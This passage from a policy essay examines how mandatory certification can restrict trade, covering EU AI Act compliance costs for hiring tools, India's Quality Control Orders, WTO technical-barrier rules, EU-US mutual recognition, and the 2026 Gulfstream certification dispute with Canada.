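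The mark applies when someone builds a high-risk system on such a model. A firm that turns a general chatbot into a hiring tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must formally take responsibility for the behaviour of a model it did not train. The model's developer must agree in writing with the firm on what information and technical access it will supply. But a company that sells a finished general-purpose system need not help firms that adapt it if it clearly forbids anyone to turn it into a high-risk system.

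### What the mark costs two suppliers

Suppose a small foreign firm sells a hiring tool to 20 employers in the EU and a large European firm sells a similar one to 2,000. Both firms assess their own compliance. The main official estimates of their costs date from April 2021, when the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2021) accompanied the proposal for the Act. The Commission took most of its cost data from a supporting study by Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, but the two documents imply very different costs for these firms.

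A cost table in the file on the European Commission's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* puts compliance with the requirements at €6,000 to €7,000 per system and verification at €3,000 to €7,500, for a one-time total of €9,000 to €14,500. The table also lists €5,000 to €8,000 a year, which the Commission's proposal attributes to human oversight by users. Each employer bears that cost whichever supplier it chooses. Renda and colleagues, quoted in Tech Monitor, estimated that setting up a quality management system and assessing one product would cost €193,000 to €330,050, plus €71,400 a year to stay compliant.

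| Estimate | Cost per customer, small foreign firm (20 customers) | Cost per customer, large European firm (2,000 customers) |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission: requirements and verification, once | €450 to €725 | €4.50 to €7.25 |
| Renda and colleagues: new quality management system and assessment, once | €9,650 to €16,503 | €97 to €165 |
| Renda and colleagues: upkeep, every year | €3,570 | €36 |

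If each employer pays €5,000 a year for the tool, the small firm earns €100,000 a year from the EU. On the Commission's figures, entry costs it 9 to 14.5 per cent of one year's revenue, which it could probably absorb. On the study's figures, entry costs about two to three years' revenue and upkeep takes most of what it earns afterwards, so it would probably stay out of the EU.

The gap comes mostly from the quality management system. *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* (Haataja and Bryson, 2021) warns against treating the two documents as one source, because the Commission left out some of the study's cost categories. Commission staff omitted quality management, reasoning that most companies making AI already had such a system, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021). The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, included quality management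 and estimated a cost of up to €400,000 for a small business. CEPS (2021), the research institute that led the study, disputed this use of its work. A reply in Tech Monitor called a company that must start from scratch a "truly exceptional case", because most companies were already subject to product safety law.

That reply is convincing for a medical device maker but much less so for a hiring-software firm, whose product was outside product safety law until the AI Act. Still, the study's figures are probably too high for a small firm today. They describe a company that starts with nothing, and the Act lets small firms simplify their technical documentation. Since the 2026 amendment, small firms without partner or linked companies can also simplify parts of their quality management, which only microenterprises could do before. Foreign firms can use both concessions. The cost for a small supplier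 probably lies between the two estimates, and nobody can narrow it down much until providers have gone through the procedure.

The large firm may well already have a quality management system. If it pays only the Commission's figure while the small firm pays the study's, the small firm's entry cost per customer is more than a thousand times higher. This gap comes from firm size, since a small firm in Lyon would face almost the same bill. The only cost specific to foreign firms is the authorised representative, which neither estimate appears to price separately. Fixed costs like these are consistent with Schmidt and Steingress's finding, from French export data, that only the largest exporters gained from common standards.

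### When an update needs a new assessment

Frequent updates are a problem for CE marking, which depends on the product on sale being the one that was assessed. A hiring tool's results can shift even if its provider doesn't change the code, because the applicants change or an outside supplier updates the underlying model. A notified body's certificate for an Annex III system can last four years, and little of the original software may remain by then.

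The Act requires a new assessment when a system is substantially modified. A change after sale is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider set out in advance in the technical documentation don't count as substantial.

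Correcting a spelling mistake in the hiring tool's menu is clearly not a substantial change. Monthly retraining on new applications isn't either, if the provider described it and its limits beforehand. Selling the tool to choose which employees to dismiss is substantial, because it changes the tool's purpose. A customer that makes a substantial change becomes the provider and takes on all the provider's duties. The hardest case is an unplanned switch to a newer language model. Average accuracy may rise while the error rate for one group of applicants gets worse. To find out whether it needs a new assessment, the provider has to repeat most of its original tests, which is much of the work of that assessment.

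A strict reading would be expensive. If four updates a year counted as substantial and each cost €3,000 to €7,500 to verify, the small firm would pay €600 to €1,500 per customer every year and the large one €6 to €15. It would also discourage repairs, because a provider might leave a known bias in place to avoid a new assessment. Under a loose reading, a provider could describe its future changes so broadly that almost nothing counts as unplanned, and the mark would refer to software that no longer exists. With self-declaration, the provider decides which reading to use, and an authority may never learn of the decision unless something goes wrong.

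Providers have a similar financial incentive not to redesign tools already on sale. Under Article 111, a hiring tool that reaches the EU market before 2 December 2027 needs no assessment until its design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling the same version to new customers. Only tools intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030. A private employer could therefore be using an unassessed tool well into the 2030s.

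## How mandatory certification keeps imports out

A certification requirement can treat every seller alike and still keep imports out, because much of its cost is fixed. Suppose a country makes certification compulsory for kettles, and the tests, paperwork and inspections cost each maker €200,000. A domestic firm that sells 100,000 kettles pays €2 a kettle. A foreign firm that sells only 2,000 there pays €100 a kettle, which is more than most kettles sell for.

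A seller will pay for certification only if it can earn the money back before the certificate expires. At a profit of €20 a kettle, that takes 10,000 sales. An importer may sell millions of kettles elsewhere, but those sales don't help recover the cost unless other countries accept the same certificate. A small domestic firm also struggles to recover the cost, while a foreign firm with large local sales can do so easily. The burden therefore depends on local sales rather than nationality, although the firms with few local sales are often foreign.

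The home firm can win the importer's 2,000 customers and also raise its price. Before the requirement, it could not charge much more than the importer did. Afterwards the importer must add €100 to its price or leave the market, so the home firm can raise its own price by more than the €2 per kettle it paid for certification. Its existing customers, who never bought imported kettles, then pay more too.

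Delay adds to the cost. If the 2,000 kettles are a year's sales, an importer that waits eight months for its certificate loses about €27,000 in profit. The wait is longer when officials have to travel abroad to inspect the factory. If they refuse foreign test results, the importer also has to pay for the same information twice. *Heterogeneous Trade Effects of Pre-Shipment Inspections*, a working paper on countries that require a third party to review goods before shipment, finds that such requirements reduce trade between countries, although they also provide information.

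### When the requirement is worth its cost

A certification requirement can be good policy even if it reduces imports. Suppose that one kettle in 10,000 starts a fire that does €50,000 of damage. The expected damage is €5 a kettle, or €500,000 a year if people buy 100,000 kettles. If certification prevents all these fires and raises the price by €3, buyers pay €300,000 more a year, but the country is still €200,000 better off, even if every importer leaves the market.

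The result changes if only the 2,000 imported kettles were dangerous. Certification would then prevent €10,000 of damage a year at the same cost of €300,000, and inspecting the imports would be far cheaper. The result also changes if a foreign laboratory's test would have caught the same faults, because the country could have had the same safety without losing the competition. A fair judgement needs an estimate of the harm avoided and a comparison with cheaper ways of avoiding it, but governments that make certification compulsory often have neither.

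### India's Quality Control Orders

India has made certification compulsory on a very large scale since 2019. A Quality Control Order turns a voluntary Indian standard into a legal requirement. Nobody may then make, import or sell the product without a licence to use the mark of the Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS), the national standards body. A 2016 law lets the government issue these orders to protect health, safety and the public interest or to prevent unfair trade practices, among other reasons.

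Published counts of India's Quality Control Orders differ, partly because some writers use "order" for a legal notification and others for each product it covers, but every count that spans several years shows at least a sixfold increase. *Decoding India's Quality Control Orders (QCOs)* (Prabhakar, 2025), a study for the Centre for Social and Economic Progress, a Delhi think tank, counts a rise from 88 products in 2019 to 765 in 2024, brought in through 166 notifications. *Recalibrating India's Quality Control Order Framework* (Kher and Jauhri, 2026) gives 187 orders on 769 products by March 2025. A government committee counted 70 products in 2016 and 790 in October 2025, according to ThePrint's *As govt starts rolling back Quality Control Orders*. Business Standard's *Quality or control* puts the number at 106 as early as 2014 and 672 by April 2024. In metals, the most heavily covered sector,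 Prabhakar found 11 covered product lines in 2019 and 162 a year later.

Many of the products are not sold to consumers. Prabhakar counts 45.7 per cent as intermediate goods, such as steel and chemicals that other factories process further, and another 13.8 per cent as capital goods such as machinery. The committee put the share of raw materials, intermediates and capital goods at nearly 70 per cent. The safety argument for certifying such goods is weaker because their buyers can often protect themselves. A mill that buys polyester fibre by the tonne can test it, write its requirements into the contract and change supplier, so it has much less of the hidden-quality problem that Akerlof described.

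The Indian government is open about its industrial aims. In a statement carried by IANS's *DPIIT notifies Quality Control Order to bolster supply chains, facilitate industry compliance* (2026), it said that its quality control orders protect consumers and "enhance the competitiveness of domestic industry". The ministries that issue the orders are often responsible for promoting the industries they regulate, which Kher and Jauhri consider a conflict of interest. They don't have to assess an order's likely costs and benefits before issuing it.

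### How the procedure works against importers

The orders apply to Indian and foreign makers alike, but the procedure is harder for foreign ones. Most orders require factory-level certification, the strictest model in general use, regardless of the product's risk. BIS inspectors must visit the plant, and a foreign applicant pays for their travel. A businessman who makes and imports steel hardware told ThePrint that the process commonly takes seven or eight months and can take more than a year. Prabhakar told the same outlet that foreign makers must also deposit a bank guarantee of $10,000 for each product.

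BIS must certify the goods itself and does not automatically accept foreign accreditation, according to *Dynamics of Toys QCO Order (CAP) on Trade Flows* (Kallummal, Gurung and colleagues, 2025). Some suppliers decided that selling to India was not worth the effort. *On quality control orders, a welcome regulatory reset* (Krishna and Sharma, 2025) reports that companies in Japan, Korea and the EU declined factory inspections for small shipments.

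Part of the BIS fee rises with the volume a licensee produces, so small sellers pay less. Kher and Jauhri recommend fixed fees, in line with practice elsewhere. Fixed fees would be more transparent, but they would cost small sellers more unless BIS set them low.

### What happened to trade

Prabhakar followed 353 product lines from 2000 to 2023 and compared trade in each before and after an order. The regression controls for tariffs, lasting differences between products, and anything that affected all products in a given year. The table gives the estimated percentage changes, with "n.s." marking those statistically indistinguishable from zero. The long-run figure is roughly the sum of the effects in the year of notification and the three years after it.

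| | Year of notification | Next year | Second year after | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All imports | −3.7 (n.s.) | −12.9 | −5.9 (n.s.) | −24.3 |
| Imports of intermediate goods | −16.0 | −17.5 | −0.5 (n.s.) | −30.3 |
| Imports of consumer goods | +22.2 | +6.4 (n.s.) | −14.1 (n.s.) | −4.1 (n.s.) |
| All exports | +11.3 (n.s.) | +10.6 | −12.8 | +8.6 (n.s.) |

Imports of intermediate goods fell most, although the safety case for regulating them is the weakest. Imports of consumer goods rose in the year of notification, perhaps because importers stocked up before enforcement began, but did not clearly change in the long run. Exports rose for a year and then fell. The study's executive summary dates both export changes a year earlier than the regression table. Prabhakar found no lasting gain in exports, though they should eventually have grown if the orders had pushed Indian manufacturers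 to make better goods.

The estimates are uncertain because both long-run import figures are only weakly significant and the government took other measures at the same time. CSEP's *India's Quality Control Orders* describes how the government restricted Chinese investment in 2020 and subsidized domestic production. The regression accounts for tariffs but not for these measures, which may have reduced imports of some of the same goods. The direction of the effect is still believable because manufacturers themselves described the shortages. They usually cite a special steel for electrical transformers, which India does not make enough of and which an order made harder to import.

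### Large and small firms inside India

A fixed cost should hurt small Indian firms as well as small importers. Prabhakar and Gupta (2026), in *Quality Control Orders in India's Chemical Sector*, tested this with data on 2,731 manufacturers that use chemicals, from the 2015 to the 2024 financial year. They compared firms by whether a quality control order covered any of their main inputs or products, allowing for differences between industries and years. By 2024, orders covered inputs used by 56.6 per cent of these firms.

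Among firms with turnover above ₹500 million, orders on inputs were associated with a 9.6 per cent rise in the value of output and a 37 per cent fall in value added (output minus the cost of inputs). Prabhakar and Gupta infer that these firms paid more for chemicals and passed part of the increase to customers. They present the figures as effects on all firms, but in their model the figures apply only to the larger ones. Smaller firms lost about 48 per cent of their profits when an order covered their inputs. When an order covered their own products, they lost 59 per cent of profits and 44 per cent of value added, while larger firms showed no significant change.

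These percentages are rough because profits can be negative, so Prabhakar and Gupta had to transform the data in a way that, they warn, prevents an exact reading in per cent. They also compared different firms in the same industry, and the exposed small firms may have been weaker to begin with. When they left out firms whose value added was negative in every year, the 37 per cent loss shrank to 22 per cent and was no longer significant. The gap between small and large firms under orders on their own products remained after this exclusion, and it is the finding that best fits the fixed-cost explanation.

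Large producers can also gain from having fewer competitors. The government committee found that Indian prices for polyester, yarn and some steel products were 15 to 30 per cent above global benchmarks, and ThePrint links this to the market power of the remaining domestic suppliers. CSEP notes that the five largest business groups held 68 per cent of the assets in basic metals in 2021, before many of the orders on metals, so the orders can't have created that concentration, but they may help preserve it.

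### The case for the orders

Defenders of the orders argue first that they protect buyers from unsafe goods. Before 2016 Indian law relied mainly on voluntary standards for toys, electrical goods and many other products, but parents can't see lead in paint or tell whether a small part will come loose. Since January 2021 toys for children up to 14 have had to meet seven standards covering physical, chemical and electrical safety. Kher and Jauhri, who criticise the system as a whole, say mandatory standards for toys can raise consumer confidence and encourage better quality.

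Kallummal and colleagues make the strongest claims for the toy order. India's toy imports fell from $318.9 million in 2018 to $40 million in 2021, while exports grew from $131.5 million in 2019 to $166.8 million in 2024. They conclude that the order improved quality and strengthened domestic manufacturing. But the import comparison starts three years before the order took effect and ends during the pandemic. Toys also had the steepest tariff increase of any sector in Prabhakar's study. Trade and shipping records can't show whether fewer children were hurt, which would require counting injuries or testing toys from shops before and after the order.

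The defenders' other concern is dumping, the sale of goods abroad at unfairly low prices. Certification is poorly suited to stopping it. A dumped steel pipe may be safe, and an exporter that dumps in bulk can spread the cost of a certificate over many pipes, while a small exporter charging fair prices can't. Anti-dumping duties deal with the price directly, as Prabhakar points out. A government that wants to stop dumping through certification has to delay or refuse licences for particular suppliers. Arun Goyal, director of the Academy of Business Studies, a Delhi think tank, told ThePrint that India does apply the orders selectively, mainly against China and to the benefit of certain large domestic firms.

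### India's partial retreat

In October 2025 a committee of NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, recommended scrapping quality control orders on 27 products, suspending them on 112 and delaying them for 69, according to Business Today's *India's quality control overhaul has finally begun* (2025). The committee accepted that the expansion of these orders reflected a commitment to quality and to confidence in Indian manufacturing, but it found the system protectionist compared with those of other large economies. The United States, the EU and Japan, for example, do not require factory-level certification for steel.

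The committee proposed sorting products by risk. As Krishna and Sharma summarise its argument, India should regulate construction steel, pressure vessels, electrical equipment and other products whose failure is dangerous, and leave bulk raw materials to voluntary standards and the market. This would end mandatory certification for many of the goods whose imports had fallen furthest, while keeping it where buyers most need it.

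The government acted quickly on part of this advice. It withdrew six chemical orders in October 2025 and fourteen more, on chemicals, polymers and fibre materials, in November. It also dropped the requirement for six products under the mines ministry, including aluminium, nickel and zinc, according to The Tribune's *India scraps QCOs across textiles, plastics, metals*. ThePrint reports that the government suspended another 55 orders on steel products. American tariffs were hurting Indian exporters at the time, which gave more weight to their complaints about expensive inputs.

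Some firms that had already paid for certification or built laboratories did not welcome the retreat. In June 2026 small stainless steel producers reported a surge in imports and asked for their quality control order to be restored, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Stainless Steel MSMEs Flag Import Surge, Seek Quality Control Order* (2026). Small firms were on both sides of the argument because such an order helps firms that make steel and harms firms that buy it.

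On 25 June 2026 the government opened an alternative route for goods under ten of the remaining orders, including those on toys, footwear, furniture and household appliances. ELP's *The Government of India introduces a transition facilitation mechanism* (2026) explains that the Transition Facilitation Order lets a manufacturer replace the strict licence with registration based on self-declaration, but only for goods it supplies to companies that the industry department has approved. An interministerial committee decides case by case. According to the Global Trade Research Initiative, an Indian think tank cited in BasisPoint Insight's *India Quality-Control Reform May Ease BIS Delays, but Add Discretion* (2026), the committee may weigh an applicant's research, use of technology and contribution to domestic supply chains, as well as its quality systems and past compliance. Only companies incorporated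 in India can apply.

Permissions normally last a year at first and can run for up to three. The committee ordinarily looks at how much the applicant has committed to invest or the production capacity it plans to install, according to ELP's *DPIIT Guidelines and Stakeholder Consultation on the Transition Facilitation Quality Control Order* (2026). These criteria are hard to explain on safety grounds. A company with good quality controls might reasonably vouch for its suppliers, but the size of its planned factory is weak evidence of whether an imported toy is safe. If self-declaration is safe enough for a large investor's suppliers, the government needs a reason other than safety to require factory inspections for everyone else's.

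India has also continued to issue these orders. A BIS list, *Upcoming QCOs notified and due for implementation*, scheduled one for linear alkyl benzene, a raw material for detergents, to take effect on 30 September 2026, and others for pipe wrenches the next day. Business Standard's *GTRI calls for review of quality control orders to ease trade barriers* (2026) reports that in August the Global Trade Research Initiative was still calling for a review, arguing that the orders raise costs and hurt small firms.

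### Japan's softball bats

Japan's treatment of American metal softball bats in the early 1980s was a more direct form of exclusion. Bats needed a safety mark to be sold in Japan. Japanese makers could have their factories registered and their designs approved, then put the mark on their bats themselves. Foreign makers could not do this, so each shipment of their bats had to pass inspection. The United States complained under the trade agreement on standards then in force, and in 1983 Japan changed its certification laws to let foreign manufacturers apply directly.

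Unlike the one-time cost in the kettle example, the importer pays for an inspection with every shipment. If an inspection costs €1,000 and a shipment holds 500 bats, each bat costs €2 more, however many the firm sells. The remedy was simpler in Japan than in India, because Japan could keep its safety requirement and open its existing procedure to foreign makers. India's procedure is already formally open to them, but its cost and delay keep them out.

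### What carries over to AI

AI certification also has a fixed cost, which burdens a small supplier of hiring tools much as it does the small kettle importer. The EU's AI Act also resembles India's refusal to accept foreign certificates in how it treats biometric systems that must be assessed by a notified body. It accepts certifiers from outside the EU only if their country has an agreement with the EU.

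India's experience with intermediate goods is relevant because a general-purpose AI model is an input to other companies' products. The AI Act requires the CE mark on the finished high-risk system, not on the model inside it, which avoids the part of India's policy that reduced imports most. If a government required local certification of every model, some foreign developers would probably stay away, as the Japanese and Korean suppliers did. Domestic software companies that build on those models would suffer first.

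AI certification under the Act lacks other features of these cases. Providers assess most high-risk systems themselves, foreign providers can use the same procedure as European ones, and nobody has to wait for an inspector to travel to a factory. Customs officers can't hold software at a port, so keeping out an uncertified system depends on finding and penalising the seller. The benefits are also harder to establish than for toys or bats, because no agreed tests show how much harm certifying a hiring tool prevents.

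## How governments contest each other's certificates

When Japan's inspection rules kept American softball bats out, the United States complained under a trade agreement and Japan changed its law. Governments can also negotiate an agreement to accept each other's certificates, or threaten the other country's exporters until that country's government gives in. The outcome of a legal complaint depends on whether the rule is justified, but a threat can succeed whether or not it is, so threats can remove a sound safety requirement as easily as a protectionist one.

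### Four tests under the WTO agreement

Four tests in the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* matter most for certification. No WTO panel has yet applied them to an AI rule, so rulings on other products are the best guide to how a case would go.

Under WTO rules, a government must treat imports no less favourably than similar domestic products. In 2012 WTO judges ruled against an American ban on clove cigarettes, which came mostly from Indonesia, because the same law left menthol cigarettes, mostly American, on sale. The judges considered whether the law hurt imports, and then whether the difference in treatment had a legitimate regulatory reason. They would apply the same two tests to the AI Act's data rules. Those rules may well cost foreign suppliers more, because the data must reflect the place where the system is used. But that requirement has a sound safety reason, so the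 EU would probably win.

A rule also may not restrict trade more than is necessary for a legitimate aim. The complaining government normally has to name an alternative that would achieve as much with less harm to trade. Australia won the case over its plain tobacco packaging partly because its opponents could not do this. Opponents of AI certification would find it even harder, because without an agreed measure of the harm that certification prevents, they could hardly prove that a lighter procedure would prevent as much. The EU could not easily prove the benefit either, but the complainant has to make its case first. The necessity test is therefore a weaker check on AI rules than on rules for products whose harms are easier to measure.

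Governments must also base their rules on international standards where suitable ones exist. Peru won a case against the EU on this ground in 2002. The EU had reserved the name "sardines" for one species of fish, although the international food standard let sellers of other species use the name with a qualifier. A foreign developer certified under ISO/IEC 42001 might make a similar argument. The EU could reply that this standard covers how an organisation works, while the AI Act requires evidence about the product. That reply would probably succeed, because the treaty lets a government depart from a standard that would be ineffective for its aim. The EU would have a weaker case if it rejected an international method for measuring something its own rules cover, such as the error rate of face-recognition software.

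The last test concerns foreign certificates. Marc Busch, a professor of trade diplomacy at Georgetown University, argued in *Europe's AI Act is going forward* (The Hill, 2023) that the agreement calls on governments to accept the work of competent foreign testers even if their procedures differ. But this duty applies only if the importing government is satisfied that the foreign procedure is equivalent, and without common tests for AI, a government can easily remain unsatisfied. The AI Act's exclusion of certifiers from countries without an EU agreement is therefore hard to challenge legally.

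If an online hiring tool counts as a service, none of these tests applies. The WTO's services treaty (GATS) governs it instead, and a member's duties under that treaty depend largely on what the member promised for each kind of service. *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT*, an academic paper on the AI Act, therefore examines the law under both treaties.

### Complaints without a final ruling

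Governments usually object to each other's rules by raising "specific trade concerns" in the WTO's committee on technical barriers to trade, where members question each other about new and planned rules. Most objections never reach a dispute panel. The EU notified the committee of the proposed AI Act in 2021. By 2023, according to Busch, China had raised five concerns covering almost every part of the proposal, including conformity assessment. Members often raise the same concern at several meetings, so the count may include repetitions. Busch predicted a wave of litigation if the EU refused to accept foreign testing.

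China has also objected to the EU's cybersecurity laws, with little open support. The WTO's *New Specific Trade Concerns* (2023), a list from June 2023, shows only China questioning the EU's proposed security rules for digital products, while a dozen members raised or backed a concern about Irish rules on alcohol. Feng (2026) reports in *China Raises Concerns Over EU Cybersecurity Act Revision and Industrial Accelerator Act* that in May 2026 China warned the WTO that two more EU proposals might break WTO rules. One would let the EU designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks. China objected in particular to the use of "non-technical risks" in 18 sectors, according to Third World Network, a research and advocacy group.

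The committee mainly makes governments publish their plans early and explain them, but it cannot order anyone to change a rule. Early notice helps small exporters, which might otherwise learn of a requirement only when a customer asks for the certificate. Azevedo (2025) studies the committee as a way to limit the fragmentation of AI rules through transparency and cooperation.

A government can ask a WTO panel for a ruling, but the losing side can block it by appealing to the Appellate Body, the WTO's appeal court. That court has had too few judges to hear a case since December 2019 because the United States has blocked appointments. The EU, China and a number of other members have agreed to use arbitration among themselves in place of appeals, but the United States has not joined them. A Chinese complaint against the AI Act could therefore end in a binding decision, while in an American complaint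 the losing side could block the result. This makes litigation much less attractive to Washington than tariffs.

### When governments accept each other's tests

The *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* (1998) between the European Community and the United States shows how hard it is to agree in advance. It covers telecommunications equipment, electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with each other), electrical safety, recreational boats, drug manufacturing and medical devices. Under Article 2, each side accepts test results from the other's laboratories and authorities, but the tests measure compliance with the importing side's requirements. For example, an American laboratory could test a radio against European rules. The manufacturer no longer had to send samples across the Atlantic, but it still had to meet two sets of rules.

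The agreement worked best for telecommunications and electromagnetic compatibility. Laboratories on both sides could measure a radio's emissions and get the same number, and both governments were already used to relying on private testers. The agreement also came into operation for recreational boats.

The electrical safety part of the 1998 EU-US agreement failed, although the tests are not much harder than those for the parts that worked. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration insisted on judging European laboratories through its own recognition programme, and the EU eventually suspended that part of the agreement. American firms also had little to gain from it, since they could already sell most electrical goods in the EU by declaring for themselves that the goods complied. More than twenty years after the agreement, *Calling on the EU-US Trade and Technology Council*, a paper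 from the Brussels trade policy think tank ECIPE, still proposed expanding it to cover machinery and electrical equipment.

Europe and the United States never put mutual recognition of medical device assessments into practice. Private notified bodies assess devices in Europe, while a public agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), makes the decisions in the United States. Consumer groups opposed handing any of that work to private bodies abroad. The TACD's *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001), from a coalition of European and American consumer organisations, called the arrangement unacceptable. It warned that looser oversight would help companies evade regulation, and that tying two countries' procedures together would make it harder for either to improve them. It also said that American regulators had conceded that recognition does not necessarily raise standards,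 and that European regulators had conceded that it should never cover decisions to approve products.

Recognition can work for narrower tasks once regulators have watched each other work, though the consumer groups had a good argument about approvals. The original provisions on drug factories also failed, but in the 2010s the FDA and European authorities observed and audited each other's inspections, and in 2017 they agreed on a replacement. By July 2019 the FDA had recognised the inspectorates of every EU member state for human medicines. This took two decades, even though both sides were checking much the same things.

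A separate agreement on marine equipment went further by recognising the rules as well as the tests. According to the US Trade Representative's *U.S.-E.U. Marine Equipment Agreement (2004)*, the goal was to let a manufacturer reach several markets by complying with one set of requirements. If a test costs €10,000, a maker whose product must meet two different standards might pay €20,000 under the 1998 model, even if one laboratory does both tests, but only €10,000 under the marine model. Negotiators could agree to this because both sides had already built their rules on international shipping safety conventions.

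AI lacks the reproducible measurements that radio equipment has and the common rules that shipping has. Biometric systems may need assessment by a notified body under the AI Act, and an agreement with the United States could let an American laboratory assess them against EU requirements. But European officials would have to trust the laboratory's judgement on data and human oversight as well as its instruments. The United States had no comparable federal requirement when the AI Act became law in 2024, so the EU would have gained little in return. Face-matching error rates are the most promising place to start, because two laboratories can test the same images and compare their results.

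### The Gulfstream dispute

Aviation regulators have relied on each other's work for decades. A type certificate is the aviation form of type approval, a public authority's approval of a design. The country where a company designs an aircraft issues the main certificate. Other countries typically validate it but may refuse or ask for more data, as Lampert and Shepardson (2026) explain in *Transport Canada certifies Gulfstream G700 and G800 jets after Trump spat*. Although the United States and Canada have a bilateral agreement on aviation safety, the US president used a threat in 2026 to speed up a Canadian decision.

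On 29 January Donald Trump accused Canada of "wrongfully, illegally, and steadfastly" refusing to certify four business jets from the American manufacturer Gulfstream. He said that until Canada approved them, the United States would decertify all Canadian-made aircraft, including the Global Express jets of Gulfstream's Montreal competitor, Bombardier, and would charge a 50 per cent tariff. A White House official later said the threat did not cover aircraft already in operation (Johnson 2026, *Trump threatens 50% tariffs & to 'decertify' Canadian-made aircraft*). The regulator, Transport Canada, approved two of the jets 17 days after the threat and the other two eight days later. The dates below come mainly from Lynch (2026), *Transport Canada Certifies Gulfstream G700 and G800*.

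| Model | US approval | Application to Canada | Canadian approval | Test reported as still due in the US in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G500 | 2018 | About 2020 | 15 February 2026 | None |
| G600 | 2019 | About 2020 | 15 February 2026 | None |
| G700 | March 2024 | 2024 | 23 February 2026 | Fuel-system icing |
| G800 | April 2025 | 2024 | 23 February 2026 | Fuel-system icing |

The Gulfstream G500, G600, G700 and G800 already had European approval, but none had Canadian approval before February. Reports conflict partly because Gulfstream reuses names. AviationPros' *Gulfstream Business Jets Receive Type Certificate Validation From Transport Canada* announced Canadian approval of a G500 years earlier, alongside the G450 and G550. That was almost certainly an older jet, since Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Transport Canada validates Gulfstream G500, G600, G700 and G800 certifications*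 (2026) dates the launch of the current G500 to 2014. Transport Canada also added the G700 and G800 to an older certificate, first issued for the G650, on 23 February, according to ch-aviation's *Transport Canada certifies G700 and G800*.

The main outstanding test concerned ice in the fuel system of the G700 and G800, which can block the flow of fuel to an engine. In December 2023 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published notice of a partial exemption, which still required a full-scale test but gave Gulfstream three years to develop and carry it out. Niles quotes the notice in *Fuel Icing Issue May Be Stalling G700/800 Canadian Certification*. Avgeekery's *Transport Canada Advances Gulfstream Certification After Trump's Tariff Threat*, written between the two Canadian decisions, put the deadlines at mid-2026 for the tests and the end of 2026 for the paperwork. It also reported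 that Canada had not accepted the exemption and wanted more proof.

Canada then approved both models about ten months before the final deadline. The Canadian Press (2026) noted that the approval came despite the FAA's concerns about icing. News reports do not establish whether Transport Canada adopted the American exemption, set its own conditions or received new evidence from Gulfstream. Canada at least no longer withheld approval because the American proof was unfinished. It may have had good technical grounds, because the EU and other authorities had also approved the G700 before the test was due.

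The G500 and G600 had no reported icing exemption. Canadian regulators reportedly wanted more information about the feedback pilots get from the electronic flight controls on all four models (Niles, *Canadian Gulfstream Certifications Still Pending*). Transport Canada's *Type Certificate Data Sheet* (2026), the formal record of the approval, adds nine published Canadian requirements for the G500 and eight for the G600, on matters such as stall warnings, the fuel system and operation after the aircraft has stood in the cold. These requirements are part of the certification basis, the rules an approved design has to meet, and are not a list of failed or waived tests, although Niles, in *Canada Certifies G500, G600 With 'Additional Requirements'*, read them as areas where the jets had fallen short. Transport Canada also left out American findings on steep-approach landings and on a cabin bulkhead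 with a pocket door, so it did not simply copy the FAA's certificate.

Canada granted the approvals the White House wanted but kept control over nearly every future delivery. Transport Canada's data sheet covers two G500s and one G600, listed by serial number, and each further aircraft needs a review of its configuration and manuals. Later changes to the FAA's data sheet do not apply automatically to these jets in Canada. Across all four models, Transport Canada approved five aircraft, which McMillin describes as unusual in *Transport Canada Takes 'Rare' Action With Gulfstream Certification*. At least six Canadian buyers had been waiting for a G500 or G600, according to Canadian Aviator's *Some Gulfstream Jets Receive TC Certification*.

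### What the approvals show about safety

Canada's speed after the threat strongly suggests that pressure affected the timing. Canadian Aviator reports that such approvals typically take less than two years, but the G500 and G600 had waited about six. The Deep Dive's *Canada Certifies Gulfstream G700 and G800 Jets, Closing Aviation Dispute With Washington* reports that Transport Minister Steven MacKinnon denied that politics drove the outcome and pointed out that Gulfstream had already applied. Bloomberg's *Canada Seeks to Resolve Gulfstream Dispute After Trump Threat* (2026) reports that he had also said he does not interfere in certification.

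The timing of the approvals does not show that Canada lowered its safety requirements, because it fits three explanations. First, officials may have been close to finishing and given the files priority. The data sheet offers some support for this, because it relies on an FAA document dated 17 December 2025 and a Canadian publication for the G500 with a 2025 number, so some of the work probably came before the threat. Second, Canada may have delayed the approvals to help Bombardier, in which case the threat removed a trade barrier without reducing safety. Third, officials may have had real doubts about the jets but approved them under pressure. Choosing between these explanations would require seeing the Canadian engineers' questions and Gulfstream's answers.

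Faults found later also need careful interpretation. In June 2026 the FAA (2026) issued a safety directive on the G700 and G800 because workers had improperly installed a strut that helps hold the engine in place, which could in theory have let an engine separate in flight. The workers made the mistake when reconnecting struts after modifying finished aircraft. A type certificate covers the design, so the directive does not show that Canada approved the design too early. The icing test is much more relevant to that question, but even a pass would not prove that Canada had enough evidence in February.

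The American threat had even less to do with safety, since nobody had alleged a fault in Bombardier's aircraft. Legal and industry experts at a London conference generally agreed that the United States had no legal basis for decertifying them, according to AIN's *Gulfstream Confirms Delay over Canadian Type Certification of Business Jets* (2026). The closest precedent came in 2022, when the EU suspended certificates for Russian aircraft after the invasion of Ukraine. The FAA never carried out the threat, as Vasile notes in *FAA Chief Expects Canada to Certify Long-Delayed Gulfstream Jets*. Decertification would have hurt Americans too, because Bombardier employs about 3,000 people in the United States and buys from some 2,800 American suppliers. Still, the United States was Bombardier's largest market, and Canada could not safely assume that the FAA wouldn't act.

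A similar bargain over an AI certificate would be much harder for outsiders to detect. Transport Canada published its requirements, its exclusions and the serial numbers it had approved, but under the AI Act the provider of a hiring tool chooses its own error thresholds and keeps the technical file private. If a government pressed an authority to accept a weaker threshold, job applicants would probably never find out.

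### American pressure on Europe's AI rules

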